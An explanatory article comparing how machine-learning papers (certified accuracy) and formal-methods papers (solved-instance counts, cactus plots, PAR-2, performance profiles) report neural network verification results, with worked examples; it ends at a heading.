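# Certified accuracy and solved-instance counts: how machine-learning and formal-methods papers report neural network verification

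## What does a neural network verifier decide, and who reports the results?

Neural network verification is the attempt to prove or refute that a trained neural network behaves as required on every input in a given set. Unlike ordinary testing, which counts mistakes on a sample of inputs, it also covers the inputs nobody has tried. Two groups of researchers do most of this work, and they report the results of the same kind of computation differently. Machine-learning researchers train networks that provably resist small disturbances of their input, and they report a percentage of test images. Researchers in formal methods, the field that proves properties of software and hardware, build the verification programs and report how many problems each one solved.

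Much of the interest in neural network verification grew out of a defect in image classifiers. Machine-learning researchers found that even the most accurate networks can change their answer when someone alters an image too slightly for a person to notice (Cordeiro, Daggitt and colleagues, 2025, *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge*). Attack programs are good at finding these altered images, called adversarial examples, but a failed attack does not show that none exists.

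### Local robustness

A classifier takes an input x, for instance the pixel values of an image, and computes a score for each possible label. Its prediction is the label with the highest score. Local robustness is the property that the classifier gives the correct label y to every input within a stated distance of x. That distance is the perturbation radius, written ε, and most papers measure it in the maximum norm, which limits how far any single pixel may move. At ε = 2/255, a pixel with brightness 100 on the usual scale of 0 to 255 may take any value from 98 to 102, and all the pixels may move at once. In symbols, with f_j for the score of label j:

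$$\text{for all } x' \text{ with } \|x' - x\|_\infty \le \varepsilon: \quad \arg\max_j f_j(x') = y$$

There are too many neighbours to check one by one. A 32-by-32-pixel colour image consists of 3,072 numbers, so at this radius it has about 5^3072 neighbours, even counting only whole-number brightness values.

Verifiers therefore work with a different statement of the same property. Kaulen, Shavit and Hoos (2026), in *Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms in IBP-based Certified Training*, write it as a question about the sign of one number, the smallest margin by which the correct label beats a rival:

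$$m = \min_{\|x' - x\|_\infty \le \varepsilon} \; \min_{j \ne y} \; \bigl( f_y(x') - f_j(x') \bigr)$$

The inner minimum selects the incorrect label with the highest score, and the outer minimum selects the input in the region where the margin is smallest. If m is positive, the correct label scores highest everywhere in the region, so the network is robust at x. If m is negative, the input that attains the minimum is a counterexample. A verifier doesn't need the exact value of m, because it can prove robustness with any lower bound above zero or disprove it with any input in the region whose margin is below zero.

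Local robustness is one of the properties that people verify. In general, a property requires every input that meets one condition to produce an output that meets another, and the same methods apply to this general form.

### Verified, falsified, undecided

A run of a verifier has three possible outcomes. "Verified" means that the program proved the property. "Falsified" means that it found a counterexample, which anyone can check by feeding it to the network. "Undecided" means that it did neither, because it ran out of time or memory or its method was too weak. Many tools print "unsat" for verified and "sat" for falsified because they search for a counterexample, and "unsat" means that none exists. In an example from its software documentation, MathWorks, the company behind MATLAB, runs a quick check on 20 images and gets 4 verified, 13 violated and 3 unproven.

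Each of those 3 images is either robust or not, so the outcome reflects a limit of the verifier. Two standard terms describe such limits. A verifier is sound if it reports a property as proved only when the property holds. It is complete if it would decide every instance given enough time, where an instance is one verification problem consisting of a network, a property and a time limit. König, Bosman and colleagues (2024) point out in *Critically Assessing the State of the Art in Neural Network Verification* that incomplete verifiers are typically still sound. The proofs from a sound but incomplete verifier are correct, but it leaves some true properties undecided however long it runs.

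### How a verifier works

Most of today's strong verifiers combine three techniques, starting with those that need the least computation. They first run an attack, usually projected gradient descent (PGD), which moves the input step by step to shrink the margin while keeping the input inside the permitted region. If the attack succeeds, the instance is falsified and the run ends. If it fails, the verifier computes quick bounds by passing the entire input region through the network layer by layer and keeping, for each neuron, a range guaranteed to contain its value. These ranges are wider than necessary because the calculation ignores some dependencies between neurons. If the resulting lower bound on the margin is still above zero, the property holds. Instances that are still undecided go to branch and bound, which splits the problem into parts and bounds each part separately.

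A toy network from Bunel, Lu and colleagues (2019), in *Branch and Bound for Piecewise Linear Neural Network Verification*, is small enough to do by hand. It has two inputs, x₁ and x₂, each between −2 and 2, and two hidden neurons with the ReLU activation function, which passes positive values through and turns negative ones into zero:

a = max(x₁ + x₂, 0), b = max(−x₁ − x₂, 0), y = −a − b

The task is to prove that y is always greater than −5. An attack might try the corner (2, 2), but y is −4 there, so it is not a counterexample. The verifier then computes bounds. The sum x₁ + x₂ lies between −4 and 4, so a and b each lie between 0 and 4, and y is at least −8. This bound is too loose to prove the property because it lets a and b both equal 4, although one of them is always zero. The verifier therefore splits on the sign of x₁ + x₂. Where the sum is positive or zero, b is zero and a is at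 most 4, so y is at least −4. By symmetry, the same bound holds where the sum is negative. Both bounds are above −5, so the property is verified after one split.

Tighter bounds can make the split unnecessary. If we enclose each ReLU between sloping straight lines instead of giving it a fixed range, we get y ≥ −4 for the toy network without splitting. Tighter bounds take longer to compute, but looser ones leave more parts to split, so much of verifier design is about balancing the two. Bunel and colleagues showed that several earlier verifiers, which looked quite different, were all special cases of branch and bound that split and bound in different ways.

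Results from VNN-COMP, the field's annual competition, give a rough idea of how much splitting helps. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) includes a deliberately minimal entry, SuperSimple, that runs an attack and quickly computed bounds and then stops. On the main set of problems, it reported 1,007 counterexamples and 544 proofs. The winner, α,β-CROWN, which adds branch and bound, reported 1,182 counterexamples and 1,982 proofs. The comparison is imperfect because α,β-CROWN ran on a machine with a graphics processor and SuperSimple did not. Still, SuperSimple reported nearly as many counterexamples but far fewer proofs, as one would expect if attacks find most counterexamples.

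### Why there is always a time limit

Each ReLU is either active (it passes its input on) or inactive (it returns zero), so splitting on the states of n ReLUs can produce up to 2ⁿ cases. Once every state is fixed, the problem is a linear program, which can be solved in polynomial time. The hard part is finding a combination of states that allows a counterexample, or showing that there is none.

*Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) argued that the problem is NP-complete, which puts it in the same class as many hard search problems. The argument encodes 3-SAT as a network. 3-SAT asks whether some assignment of true and false satisfies a list of clauses with three terms each. The network uses a ReLU to compute whether a clause holds, as 1 − max(0, 1 − (q₁ + q₂ + q₃)), where q₁, q₂ and q₃ are the values of the clause's terms, and it reaches a target output only if all the clauses hold.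 Because network inputs can take any value between 0 and 1, the construction also needs a device that forces each one to be exactly 0 or 1.

That device did not work because, as Sälzer and Lange (2021) noticed in *Reachability Is NP-Complete Even for the Simplest Neural Networks*, it also let through every value between 0 and 1. They replaced it with max(0, ½ − x) + max(0, x − ½) − ½, which equals zero only at x = 0 and x = 1, and repaired a gap in the other half of the proof. This confirmed the original conclusion, and they strengthened it by showing that the problem is NP-hard even for networks with just one layer. Their expanded version, *Reachability In Simple Neural Networks* (2022), shows that the problem stays NP-hard when every activation is a ReLU. The 2021 paper also shows that the problem can be solved in polynomial time if the number of ReLUs has a fixed bound, but networks of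 practical interest have too many for this to help much.

NP-hardness rules out a method that is fast on every instance (unless P equals NP), but many instances are easy. Run times therefore vary enormously. Some instances take under a second, while one team of benchmark designers remarks in the report by Ladner and colleagues that a single instance can take multiple days. Experiments need a time limit, so a complete verifier is complete only in principle and leaves some instances undecided, as other verifiers do.

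### One record, two ways to sort it

Each run produces a record of the network, the property, the verifier, the time limit, the outcome and the run time. VNN-COMP publishes these records in a results file for each tool. Machine-learning researchers produce them too, for example with CTRAIN, a software library for certified training. Certified training optimises a provable bound on the worst-case loss so that the network is easier to verify. CTRAIN's verification routine runs α,β-CROWN on a network with a default limit of 600 seconds and gets back the run time and one of "sat", "unsat" or "timeout/unknown".

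A machine-learning paper usually keeps the verifier fixed and compares networks, whereas a typical formal-methods evaluation keeps the networks fixed and compares verifiers. Kaulen and colleagues, for example, compare certified training methods by training many networks and computing each one's certified accuracy on the same test images at the same perturbation radius. Certified accuracy is the share of test inputs for which the network's classification is correct and provably robust. On the formal-methods side, VNN-COMP 2026 ran 13 tools on the same 3,618 instances and counted how many each tool solved, with a cactus plot showing how the count grows with the time allowed.

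This tendency has exceptions. Bunel and colleagues published their comparison of verifiers in a machine-learning journal, and so did König and colleagues, who ran complete verifiers on 79 image classifiers and counted solved instances. What a paper compares predicts its unit better than where it was published. Papers that compare the safety of networks tend to report a percentage of images, while papers that compare how much verifiers can prove tend to report a count of problems.

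### Two papers from 2017

The habit of counting solved problems owes a good deal to work on ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. An early design stored its advice in a lookup table of more than 2 gigabytes, which was worryingly large for certified avionics. Engineers tried replacing the table with 45 small neural networks that together need less than 3 megabytes. Each network has 300 ReLUs, takes five measurements, such as the distance to the other aircraft and the speeds of both, and scores five advisories, from "clear of conflict" to "strong right". Earlier verification tools had handled networks with 10 or 20 hidden neurons. Katz and colleagues built Reluplex for these larger networks by extending the simplex method for linear programs. Reluplex allows a ReLU's input and output to be temporarily inconsistent, repairs the inconsistencies one at a time, and splits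 on a ReLU only after repairing it repeatedly.

The first results table in the Reluplex paper compares six solvers on eight simple properties, much as a small competition would. The time limit was four hours, and the table gives a solution time or a dash for each attempt. Reluplex solved all eight, in 2 to 93 seconds. The commercial optimiser Gurobi solved three. Of the four general-purpose logic solvers, two solved two properties each and the others solved none.

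The main table in the Reluplex paper has a row for each of ten safety properties and gives the number of networks tested, the result, the total time and the number of splits. One property requires that the score for "clear of conflict" stay below a threshold when the other aircraft is distant and much slower. Reluplex proved it for 41 networks in a total of 394,517 seconds and timed out on the other 4. A related property failed on 35 of 36 networks, but the team later judged this behaviour acceptable. Across the table's 171 pairs of network and property, Reluplex verified 130, falsified 36 and left 5 undecided. One of the proofs took 50 hours.

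A third table reports local robustness at five arbitrarily chosen inputs and five radii. Katz and colleagues require only that the label stay the same within the radius, whether or not it is correct. At one input, the proof took 6 seconds for a radius of 0.01 and about four hours for a radius of 0.1. Five inputs are far too few to judge the network's overall robustness, and the table is meant only to show what the solver can do.

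In November 2017, Wong and Kolter, in *Provable defenses against adversarial examples via the convex outer adversarial polytope*, changed the network itself instead of using an exact solver like Reluplex. Their method constructs a convex region that contains every activation a perturbation could produce. This region is larger than the true set but easy to compute with. The method then trains the network to do well even at the worst point in the region.

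Their main results table has a row for each network, standard or robustly trained, and four columns of error rates: on clean test inputs, under the one-step FGSM attack, under the stronger PGD attack, and a proved upper bound on the error under any attack within the radius. For the robust network on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, the four figures at ε = 0.1 are 1.80%, 3.93%, 4.11% and 5.82%. The last figure is a precursor of certified accuracy, since subtracting it from 100% shows that at least 94.18% of the test images are correctly classified and provably robust. The network misclassified 4.11% of the images under PGD, and the proof failed on 5.82%, so about 1.7% of the test set, or 170 digits, are undecided. The table has no column for these images, and they are all included as errors in the proved bound.

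## How is a certified-accuracy table made, and what does it say?

Papers on certified training still follow the pattern of Wong and Kolter's 2017 table, but they report the share of images with a proof rather than the share without one. Images the verifier cannot decide still count as failures, so the figure depends on the verifier as well as the network.

### From verifier outcomes to a percentage

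Take a test set of N labelled images and run a verifier on each of them at the same radius ε. Certified accuracy is the share of runs that end in a proof:

$$\mathrm{CA}(\varepsilon) = \frac{1}{N} \sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathbf{1}\bigl[\text{the verifier proves } \arg\max_j f_j(x') = y_i \text{ for all } \|x' - x_i\|_\infty \le \varepsilon\bigr]$$

The symbol **1**[·] equals 1 if the statement in the brackets is true and 0 otherwise. The formula needs no separate condition for correct classification. The region around an image includes the image itself, so a sound verifier can't prove the property if the network misclassifies the clean image.

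Now write V, F and U for the numbers of verified, falsified and undecided images, and count every misclassified image under F. Certified accuracy is V/N. Since U appears only in the denominator, an image on which the verifier ran out of time lowers the result exactly as much as an image with a counterexample. The true robust accuracy, RA, is the share of test images at which the network really is robust. It includes the verified images and an unknown number of the undecided ones, so

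$$\frac{V}{N} \;\le\; \mathrm{RA} \;\le\; \frac{V+U}{N}$$

Certified accuracy is a lower bound on robust accuracy if the verifier is sound. An attack gives an upper bound. If it finds counterexamples for A of the N images, counting misclassified images among them, then at most N − A images are robust, and the accuracy under attack is (N − A)/N. The gap between the bounds widens when the attack misses counterexamples or the verifier fails to certify robust images. *SoK* (Li, Xie and Li, 2020), a survey of certified robustness, describes attacks and verification as approaching the same quantity from opposite sides.

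### One row, column by column

A recent example comes from Melis, Martínez Del Rincón and Sharma (2026), in *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation*. Their method starts from a "teacher" network that learned from adversarial examples, which makes it hard to attack but also hard to verify. A "student" network then learns to imitate the teacher, while a second term in its training loss keeps its provable bounds tight. For one setting they report:

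| Network | Data set | Radius ε | Architecture | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under attack | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Student | CIFAR-10 | 2/255 | CNN7 | 79.21% | 68.39% | 65.08% |
| Teacher | CIFAR-10 | 2/255 | CNN7 | 88.67% | 72.41% | ≈ 0 |

CIFAR-10 is a collection of small colour photographs in ten classes, such as airplanes and frogs. Its test set has 10,000 images, so each image accounts for 0.01 percentage points of accuracy.

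The printed table has no column for the architecture because all its networks are of the same type, CNN7, which has seven convolutional and linear layers and is the usual choice in this literature. Mao, Balauca and Vechev (2025), in *CTBENCH*, a library and benchmark for certified training, report that it has over 10 million parameters. Other papers use much smaller networks. For example, the ones with certified training in *Certified Robustness via Sparse Second-Order Cone Relaxations* (2026) have 166,406 parameters for handwritten digits and 416,506 for CIFAR-10. The design can matter more than the training method. At the larger radius of 8/255, Melis and colleagues list a best certified accuracy of 40.39%, for SortNet, whose architecture limits how fast its output can change. Their own method reaches 35.84%, the best among ReLU networks.

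The student classifies 7,921 of the 10,000 clean images correctly, or 79.21%. Mao and colleagues get 91.27% from a CNN7 with ordinary training, so being easy to verify lowers the student's clean accuracy by about 12 points.

The last two columns come from a sequence of checks. An image that the network misclassifies counts as a failure. The remaining images go to AutoAttack, a standard set of attacks, and those that survive it go to the verifier α,β-CROWN. AutoAttack succeeded on 1,082 of the correctly classified images, which leaves 6,839, and α,β-CROWN proved 6,508 of these robust. The other 331 have neither a proof nor a successful AutoAttack attack. The table doesn't show whether the verifier reached no result on them or found counterexamples that AutoAttack had missed. Either way, the student's true robust accuracy lies between 65.08% and 68.39%.

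For the teacher, the same reasoning gives a range from about 0 to 72.41%. The teacher does better than the student under attack and might well be the more robust network, but readers can't tell from this table because the verifier proved almost nothing about the teacher. A network with a certified accuracy near zero may be fragile, or it may be robust but too hard to analyse.

### The usual radii

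Most of these tables use some or all of five settings: MNIST at 0.1 and 0.3, CIFAR-10 at 2/255 and 8/255, and TinyImageNet, which has 200 classes of 64-by-64-pixel photographs, at 1/255. These radii follow precedent. Melis and colleagues chose them to match recent literature, and Kaulen and colleagues follow an evaluation protocol that De Palma and others published in 2024. Wong and Kolter had already used 0.1 for MNIST in 2017, and the oldest TinyImageNet result at 1/255 that Mao and colleagues quote dates from 2020. Fixed radii make results comparable from year to year, which is a good reason to keep them, but they have little to do with how much a camera or an attacker would alter an image.

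The radii for MNIST are much larger than the others. On a scale from 0 to 1, a radius of 0.3 lets each pixel change by up to 76 brightness levels. MNIST digits are mostly pure black and white, so a black pixel can rise only to 0.3 and a white one can fall only to 0.7. Rounding every pixel at 0.5 would undo the change. Natural photographs have no such gap between light and dark, so changes of this size would destroy much of their content.

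A proof at radius 2/255 also covers every smaller radius, because the smaller region lies inside the larger one, but it gives no information about 3/255. Among images certified at 2/255, one that fails at 2.1/255 counts the same as one that is safe up to 20/255.

Comparing rows doesn't show how one network's robustness declines as the radius grows, because the rows may describe different networks. Mao and colleagues report a certified accuracy of 64.41% at 2/255 and 35.41% at 8/255 for MTL-IBP, a training method that adds the loss under attack to a loss computed from provable bounds. These results come from two networks, each trained for its own radius, with clean accuracies of 78.82% and 54.28%. They show what the method can achieve when researchers train a network for each radius.

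### Details outside the table

The main results tables in Mao et al., Kaulen et al. and Melis et al. have no columns for the verifier, time limit, hardware or total verification time. Readers have to look for these in the text and appendices.

Mao and colleagues describe their verification fairly thoroughly. They try two fast methods on each image and run the stronger verifier MN-BaB only where these fail, with a limit of 1,000 seconds per image. They name the graphics processors (an NVIDIA RTX 2080 Ti or an L4, depending on the setting) and list a verification time for each network with certified training. The MTL-IBP network at 2/255 took about 270,000 seconds, or 75 hours. Kaulen and colleagues used α,β-CROWN on H100 processors, also with 1,000 seconds per image, except on MNIST, where they cut the limit to 300. They trained many networks with each method and verified a selection of the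 best. At 2/255 this took 1,311 hours for the MTL-IBP networks alone. Melis and colleagues also used α,β-CROWN, but they took most of the competing results in their main table from Mao and colleagues, who had used MN-BaB. The table's certified-accuracy column therefore mixes results from two verifiers without marking which verifier produced each.

How much this matters depends on the verifiers. Mao and colleagues ran three methods on the same CIFAR-10 networks at 2/255. The weakest is interval bound propagation (IBP), which passes a simple range for each neuron through the network. CROWN-IBP is somewhat tighter, and MN-BaB adds branch and bound.

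| Training method | Certified by IBP | Certified by CROWN-IBP | Certified by MN-BaB |
|---|---|---|---|
| IBP | 54.22% | 54.57% | 55.99% |
| MTL-IBP | 0.62% | 23.31% | 64.41% |

The network in the bottom row is the same in all three columns, but its certified accuracy goes from less than 1% to 64%. The ranking also changes, with IBP training looking far better under a verifier that takes little compute and worse under MN-BaB. Switching between strong verifiers matters much less. When Mao and colleagues compared MN-BaB with OVAL, another verifier based on branch and bound, the two disagreed on only 15 of 10,000 images at this radius. Mixing strong verifiers in one column is therefore a smaller problem than it sounds, at least for networks trained with certified training, although different time limits can still affect the result.

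### How many images?

Verification takes a lot of computation, so researchers sometimes run it on only part of the test set. Kaulen and colleagues used test sets of 10,000 images, and the image counts that Mao and colleagues give for MNIST and CIFAR-10 also add up to 10,000. But for networks trained only on adversarial examples, Mao and colleagues entered "≈ 0" after trying only the first 10 images and proving none within the limit. Melis and colleagues give the same basis for their teacher networks.

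Ten images are weak evidence. Even if the verifier could prove a quarter of the test set, a random sample of ten would contain no provable image about 6% of the time. The entry is probably roughly right, since such networks are known to be hard to verify, but "none of 10" would be more accurate.

For larger samples, the standard error of a proportion, √(p(1 − p)/N), roughly measures the uncertainty. At a certified accuracy of 65%, the 95% margin of error is about 1 point with 10,000 images, 3 points with 1,000 and 9 points with 100. The student network above leads the best earlier ReLU network by about half a point, and a subset of 1,000 images would be far too small to establish that lead on its own.

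Comparisons are more reliable when both networks are tested on the same images, because networks tend to fail on the same ones. Mao and colleagues found 2,350 CIFAR-10 images that the verifier could not certify at 2/255 for any of six networks, each trained with a different method. If the failures had been independent, the expected number would have been 35. Results from two papers that use different subsets may therefore differ because one subset contains more of the hard images.

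### Randomized smoothing

Some certified accuracies come from a very different procedure. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, start with any classifier f and build a new one, g, by adding random noise to the input. The smoothed classifier g returns whichever class f is most likely to return when each pixel value receives Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ:

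$$g(x) = \arg\max_c \; \Pr\bigl[f(x + \eta) = c\bigr], \qquad \eta \sim \mathcal{N}(0, \sigma^2 I)$$

Suppose that f returns class A on noisy copies of x with probability at least p, where p is above one half. An attacker who moves x by δ moves the whole cloud of noisy copies by δ. Out of all the classifiers that fit what we know about f, the worst is one whose boundary is a flat surface at right angles to δ. Even for that one, the probability of class A after the move is Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − ‖δ‖₂/σ), where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution and ‖δ‖₂ is the ordinary Euclidean length of δ. Class A remains the most likely class as long as this probability is above one half, which gives the certified radius

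$$R = \sigma \, \Phi^{-1}(p)$$

The argument uses nothing about the inside of f, so it works for networks far too large for the verifiers described so far. The difficulty is that nobody can compute p exactly for a neural network. Cohen and colleagues estimate it by sampling:

1. Run f on 100 noisy copies of the image and take the most frequent class as a guess for A.
2. Run f on 100,000 fresh noisy copies and count how often it returns A.
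3. Turn the count into a lower confidence bound on p that is wrong with probability at most α = 0.001.
4. If the bound is above one half, return class A and the radius σΦ⁻¹(p), with the bound in place of p. Otherwise abstain.

If 99,000 of the 100,000 copies are classified as A, for instance, the lower bound on p is about 0.989, and with σ = 0.5 the radius is about 1.1. Even if all 100,000 copies agree, the lower bound is 0.001^(1/100,000), or about 0.99993, so the radius can't exceed about 3.8σ. Plots of certified accuracy against the radius therefore drop suddenly to zero at that point, however robust the classifier is.

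Cohen and colleagues count an image as certified at radius r if the procedure returns the correct class with a radius of at least r. Abstentions count as failures, as undecided images do elsewhere. On ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, they reached a certified accuracy of 49% at a Euclidean radius of 0.5 and 12% at a radius of 3. They certified the full CIFAR-10 test set but only 500 images from ImageNet, where each image took 110 seconds. At that rate, the 50,000 images in the usual validation set would take 64 days. With 500 images, the 95% margin of error on the 49% figure is more than 4 percentage points.

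### Why smoothing needs its own column

The certificate covers g, not the original network f. To get the protection, a user has to run g, which classifies many noisy copies of the input for each prediction and sometimes abstains, giving no answer. Cohen and colleagues found that their ImageNet classifier abstained 12% of the time with 100 copies per prediction and 1% of the time with 10,000. They also point out that an attacker could make abstentions much more common by altering images so that two classes are almost equally likely.

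The certificate can also be wrong by chance, even if the software has no errors. Li and colleagues call verification deterministic if it never certifies a non-robust input, and probabilistic if it may do so with a small, known probability. With α = 0.001 and 10,000 images, up to 10 certificates could be false on average. Cohen and colleagues therefore call their measure "approximate" certified accuracy, although they show that the correction for these errors is negligible when α is small.

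Cohen and colleagues also limit the Euclidean length of the whole perturbation, whereas the limit in the tables above applies to the change in each pixel value. Changing all 3,072 values of a CIFAR-10 image by 2/255 gives a Euclidean distance of 0.43, and changing them all by 8/255 gives 1.74. A Euclidean radius of 0.5 therefore covers the smaller of these two standard settings but falls well short of the larger.

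Mao and colleagues put both kinds of result in one column, in a comparison they call preliminary. At a radius of 2/255 on CIFAR-10, the best smoothed classifier reaches 51.98%, against 64.41% for MTL-IBP. Because the radius is the same and the gap is too large for false certificates to explain, the comparison is useful as a rough guide to which approach certifies more images at this radius. But readers can't tell from the column alone that the smoothed result is a high-probability statement about a noisy procedure, while the MTL-IBP result is a proof about a fixed network.

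Even among smoothing results, the choice of statistical method can change the certified accuracy of the same classifier. The formula σΦ⁻¹(p) treats all the other classes as one. A more general version uses the probability of the runner-up class and can certify a larger radius, but it needs simultaneous confidence bounds on several probabilities. Delattre, Caillon and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging the Theoretical Gap in Randomized Smoothing*, argue that some earlier work divided the permitted error, α, between these bounds incorrectly. The safe correction divides α by the number of classes, which for ImageNet lowers it from one in a thousand to one in a million and shrinks the radius again. Delattre and colleagues recover part of the lost radius by grouping unlikely classes together.

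### Average certified radius

The verifiers behind the earlier tables answer yes or no at a radius that the researcher picks beforehand. Smoothing returns a separate radius for each image, so a single run yields certified accuracy at every radius. Many smoothing papers condense this curve into one number, the average certified radius (ACR):

$$\mathrm{ACR} = \frac{1}{N} \sum_{i=1}^{N} R_i \cdot \mathbf{1}[\hat{c}_i = y_i]$$

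Here R_i is the radius for image i and ĉ_i is the class the procedure returns. Wrong answers and abstentions contribute zero. ACR is also the area under the curve of certified accuracy against radius, because each correctly classified image adds 1/N to the height of the curve from 0 to R_i.

Averaging removes the dependence on one conventional radius, but it lets large radii on some images make up for small ones on others, a problem that critics of the measure have raised. If one classifier has a radius of 1 on half the images and zero on the rest, and another has a radius of 0.5 on every image, both have an ACR of 0.5. But at a radius of 0.4, the first has a certified accuracy of 50% and the second has 100%.

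## How is a solved-instance report made, and what does it say?

Unlike a certified-accuracy table, which usually starts from a standard test set, a solved-instance report requires researchers to choose the problems themselves. The number solved depends heavily on which ones they choose.

### Choosing the instances

Some designers choose instances at random. safeNLP, a benchmark in VNN-COMP 2026, uses two small networks that classify sentences after a language model has turned each sentence into a list of numbers. For each instance, a verifier must determine whether a network gives the right label everywhere in a box that encloses several rewordings of one sentence. The designers drew 1,080 of these boxes at random.

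Other designers select images by difficulty. For a benchmark on CIFAR-100, a 100-class relative of CIFAR-10, the α,β-CROWN team removed every image on which CROWN, a fast bounding method, could already prove robustness. SuperSimple, the minimal entry that relies on bounds of this kind, then proved none of the 200 instances, while α,β-CROWN proved 127. For a benchmark of vision transformers, the team also removed the images on which a PGD attack with 1,000 restarts found a counterexample. Konstantin Kaulen, who designed a benchmark from networks with certified training, grouped images by how long α,β-CROWN took on them and sampled from each group, including the images on which it timed out.

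Filtering makes sense, because an instance that every tool solves in a second doesn't show which tools are better. But the share of solved instances then describes only the filtered set, so it's a poor guide to how often verification succeeds on ordinary images.

The competition's organizers also try to stop teams from tuning their tools to individual instances. On the VNN-COMP website, they ask each proposer for a program that generates instances from a random seed. Teams chose their settings before the final test sets became public, according to *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025).

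### Limits and outcomes

The proposer of a VNN-COMP benchmark sets a time limit for each instance. The rules cap the total for one benchmark at six hours, although Ladner and colleagues list two benchmarks with larger budgets. Six hours allows 116 seconds for each of the 186 ACAS Xu instances, whose properties sometimes took Reluplex days. The safeNLP benchmark allows 20 seconds per instance. The organisers run every tool on a rented Amazon machine, which each tool's team picks from three types of equal cost. Tools take between 0.9 and 10.9 seconds to start, so the organisers time each one on trivial networks and adjust its limits to compensate.

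An undecided instance counts as unsolved whether the tool timed out, ran out of memory, hit an error or returned "unknown". But these causes mean different things. A tool that timed out might have succeeded with another minute. SuperSimple returns "unknown" when its bounds are too weak, and more time wouldn't help. Bright, a tool from the University of Kent, supports only fully connected and convolutional networks with ReLUs. It has no answers on vision transformers because its developers haven't added support for them yet, so the missing answers aren't evidence of a weak algorithm.

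### A cactus plot by hand

To see how a cactus plot works, take two invented tools, A and B, and six instances with a limit of 100 seconds each:

| Instance | Tool A | Tool B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 s | 10 s |
| 2 | 2 s | 12 s |
| 3 | 4 s | 20 s |
| 4 | 60 s | timeout |
| 5 | timeout | 30 s |
| 6 | timeout | 50 s |

To draw a tool's curve, sort its successful run times from shortest to longest and go up one step at each of them. The curve for A steps up at 1, 2, 4 and 60 seconds, and the curve for B at 10, 12, 20, 30 and 50 seconds. At selected times, the heights are:

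| Time allowed per instance | Solved by A | Solved by B |
|---|---|---|
| 5 s | 3 | 0 |
| 15 s | 3 | 2 |
| 20 s | 3 | 3 |
| 30 s | 3 | 4 |
| 60 s | 4 | 5 |
| 100 s | 4 | 5 |

The curves meet at 20 seconds, and B is ahead from 30 seconds on. With a 15-second limit, A would win by 3 solved instances to 2, but with a 100-second limit, B wins by 5 to 4.

These plots are standard in research on SAT solvers, which are programs for logical problems such as 3-SAT. *SAT Competition All Time Winners on SAT Competition 2011 Benchmarks*, by Biere, Fleury and colleagues, plots 24 solvers dating from 1992 to 2022, with time on the horizontal axis and solved instances on the vertical axis. Other researchers swap the axes. CRIL, a French computer-science laboratory, does this in a plot that shows memory instead of time.

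Sorting the times removes the link between each time and its instance. In the example, the plot doesn't show that only A solved instance 4 and only B solved instances 5 and 6. A third tool could take 1, 2, 4 and 60 seconds on a different set of four instances and have the same curve as A.

In a results table from an early SAT contest, hosted by JKU (Johannes Kepler University Linz), the solver MiniSat 2.0 leads with 73 solved instances and Eureka 2006 has 67. But Eureka solved all 20 instances in one family, while MiniSat solved 14. In another family of 10 instances, MiniSat solved 9 and Eureka solved none. Someone choosing a solver for problems like those in the first family should prefer Eureka, despite its lower total.

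VNN-COMP 2026 has similar cases. On a 50-instance benchmark derived from ACAS Xu, PyRAT solved 40 instances, all with proofs, and Vibecheck solved 38, with 34 proofs and 4 counterexamples. So PyRAT missed the 4 instances where Vibecheck found counterexamples, and Vibecheck missed at least 6 that PyRAT solved. In *Solver Geometry Heatmaps*, Vinyals shows such differences between SAT solvers by adding up, for each pair of solvers, how far each beats the other on the instances where it does better. Measured by solved instances, B beats A by two in the example above, and A beats B by one.

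### Averages, PAR-2 and performance profiles

A tool's average run time depends on how unsolved instances are handled. If we keep only the instances that both tools solved, A averages 2.3 seconds and B averages 14, so A looks six times as fast even though B solved more. Dolan and Moré criticised this practice in *Benchmarking Optimization Software with Performance Profiles* (2002) because it biases the results against the most robust solvers. They added that a few very hard problems can dominate an average, and that the choice of any penalty for failures is subjective.

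SAT researchers often accept a penalty anyway. Their penalised average run time, PAR-2, counts each unsolved instance as twice the time limit T:

$$\text{PAR-2} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} c_i, \qquad c_i = \begin{cases} t_i & \text{if the tool solves instance } i \text{ in time } t_i\\ 2T & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

With T = 100 seconds, A gets (1 + 2 + 4 + 60 + 200 + 200)/6 = 77.8 seconds and B gets 53.7. Lower is better, so B wins. The factor of 2 is a convention, and a larger factor would bring the ranking closer to a ranking by number of solved instances.

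Dolan and Moré's own solution was the performance profile, which compares each run time with the best time that any solver achieved on the same problem. If t_{p,s} is the time solver s takes on problem p, the performance ratio and the profile are

$$r_{p,s} = \frac{t_{p,s}}{\min_{s'} t_{p,s'}}, \qquad \rho_s(\tau) = \frac{\text{number of problems with } r_{p,s} \le \tau}{\text{number of problems}}$$

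The value ρ_s(1) is the share of problems on which the solver was fastest. For large τ, the curve levels off at the share of problems it solved. In the example, A was fastest on instances 1 to 4, so its profile starts at 4/6 and stays there. B starts at 2/6, reaches A's share at τ = 6 and exceeds it at τ = 10, when instance 1 is added to its count.

Dolan and Moré tried this on four optimisation programs and 44 problems from optimal control and parameter estimation, stopping any run after an hour. LOQO was fastest on about 61% of the problems, while SNOPT was fastest less often but solved over 90%. One plot shows both facts, and a change in the result on one problem moves a curve by at most 1/44. One weakness is that a program's profile depends on which other programs are in the comparison. If A were removed from the example, B would be the fastest on every problem it solved, and its profile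 would start at 5/6.

*Best practices for comparing optimization algorithms* (2017) credits Dolan and Moré with making performance profiles mainstream, though earlier researchers had drawn similar graphs. Performance profiles remain among the most widely used tools in continuous optimisation, according to *Benchmarking Optimization Algorithms with Quality Profiles and Test Set Profiles* (2026). VNN-COMP uses cactus plots instead.

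A report can also measure computation in units other than seconds. *Hierarchical Verification for Adversarial Robustness* (Lim, Urtasun and Yumer, 2020) compares exact verifiers by running time and by how many convex programs (a tractable kind of optimisation problem) each had to solve. The number of convex programs depends much less on the machine than running time does.

### The virtual best solver

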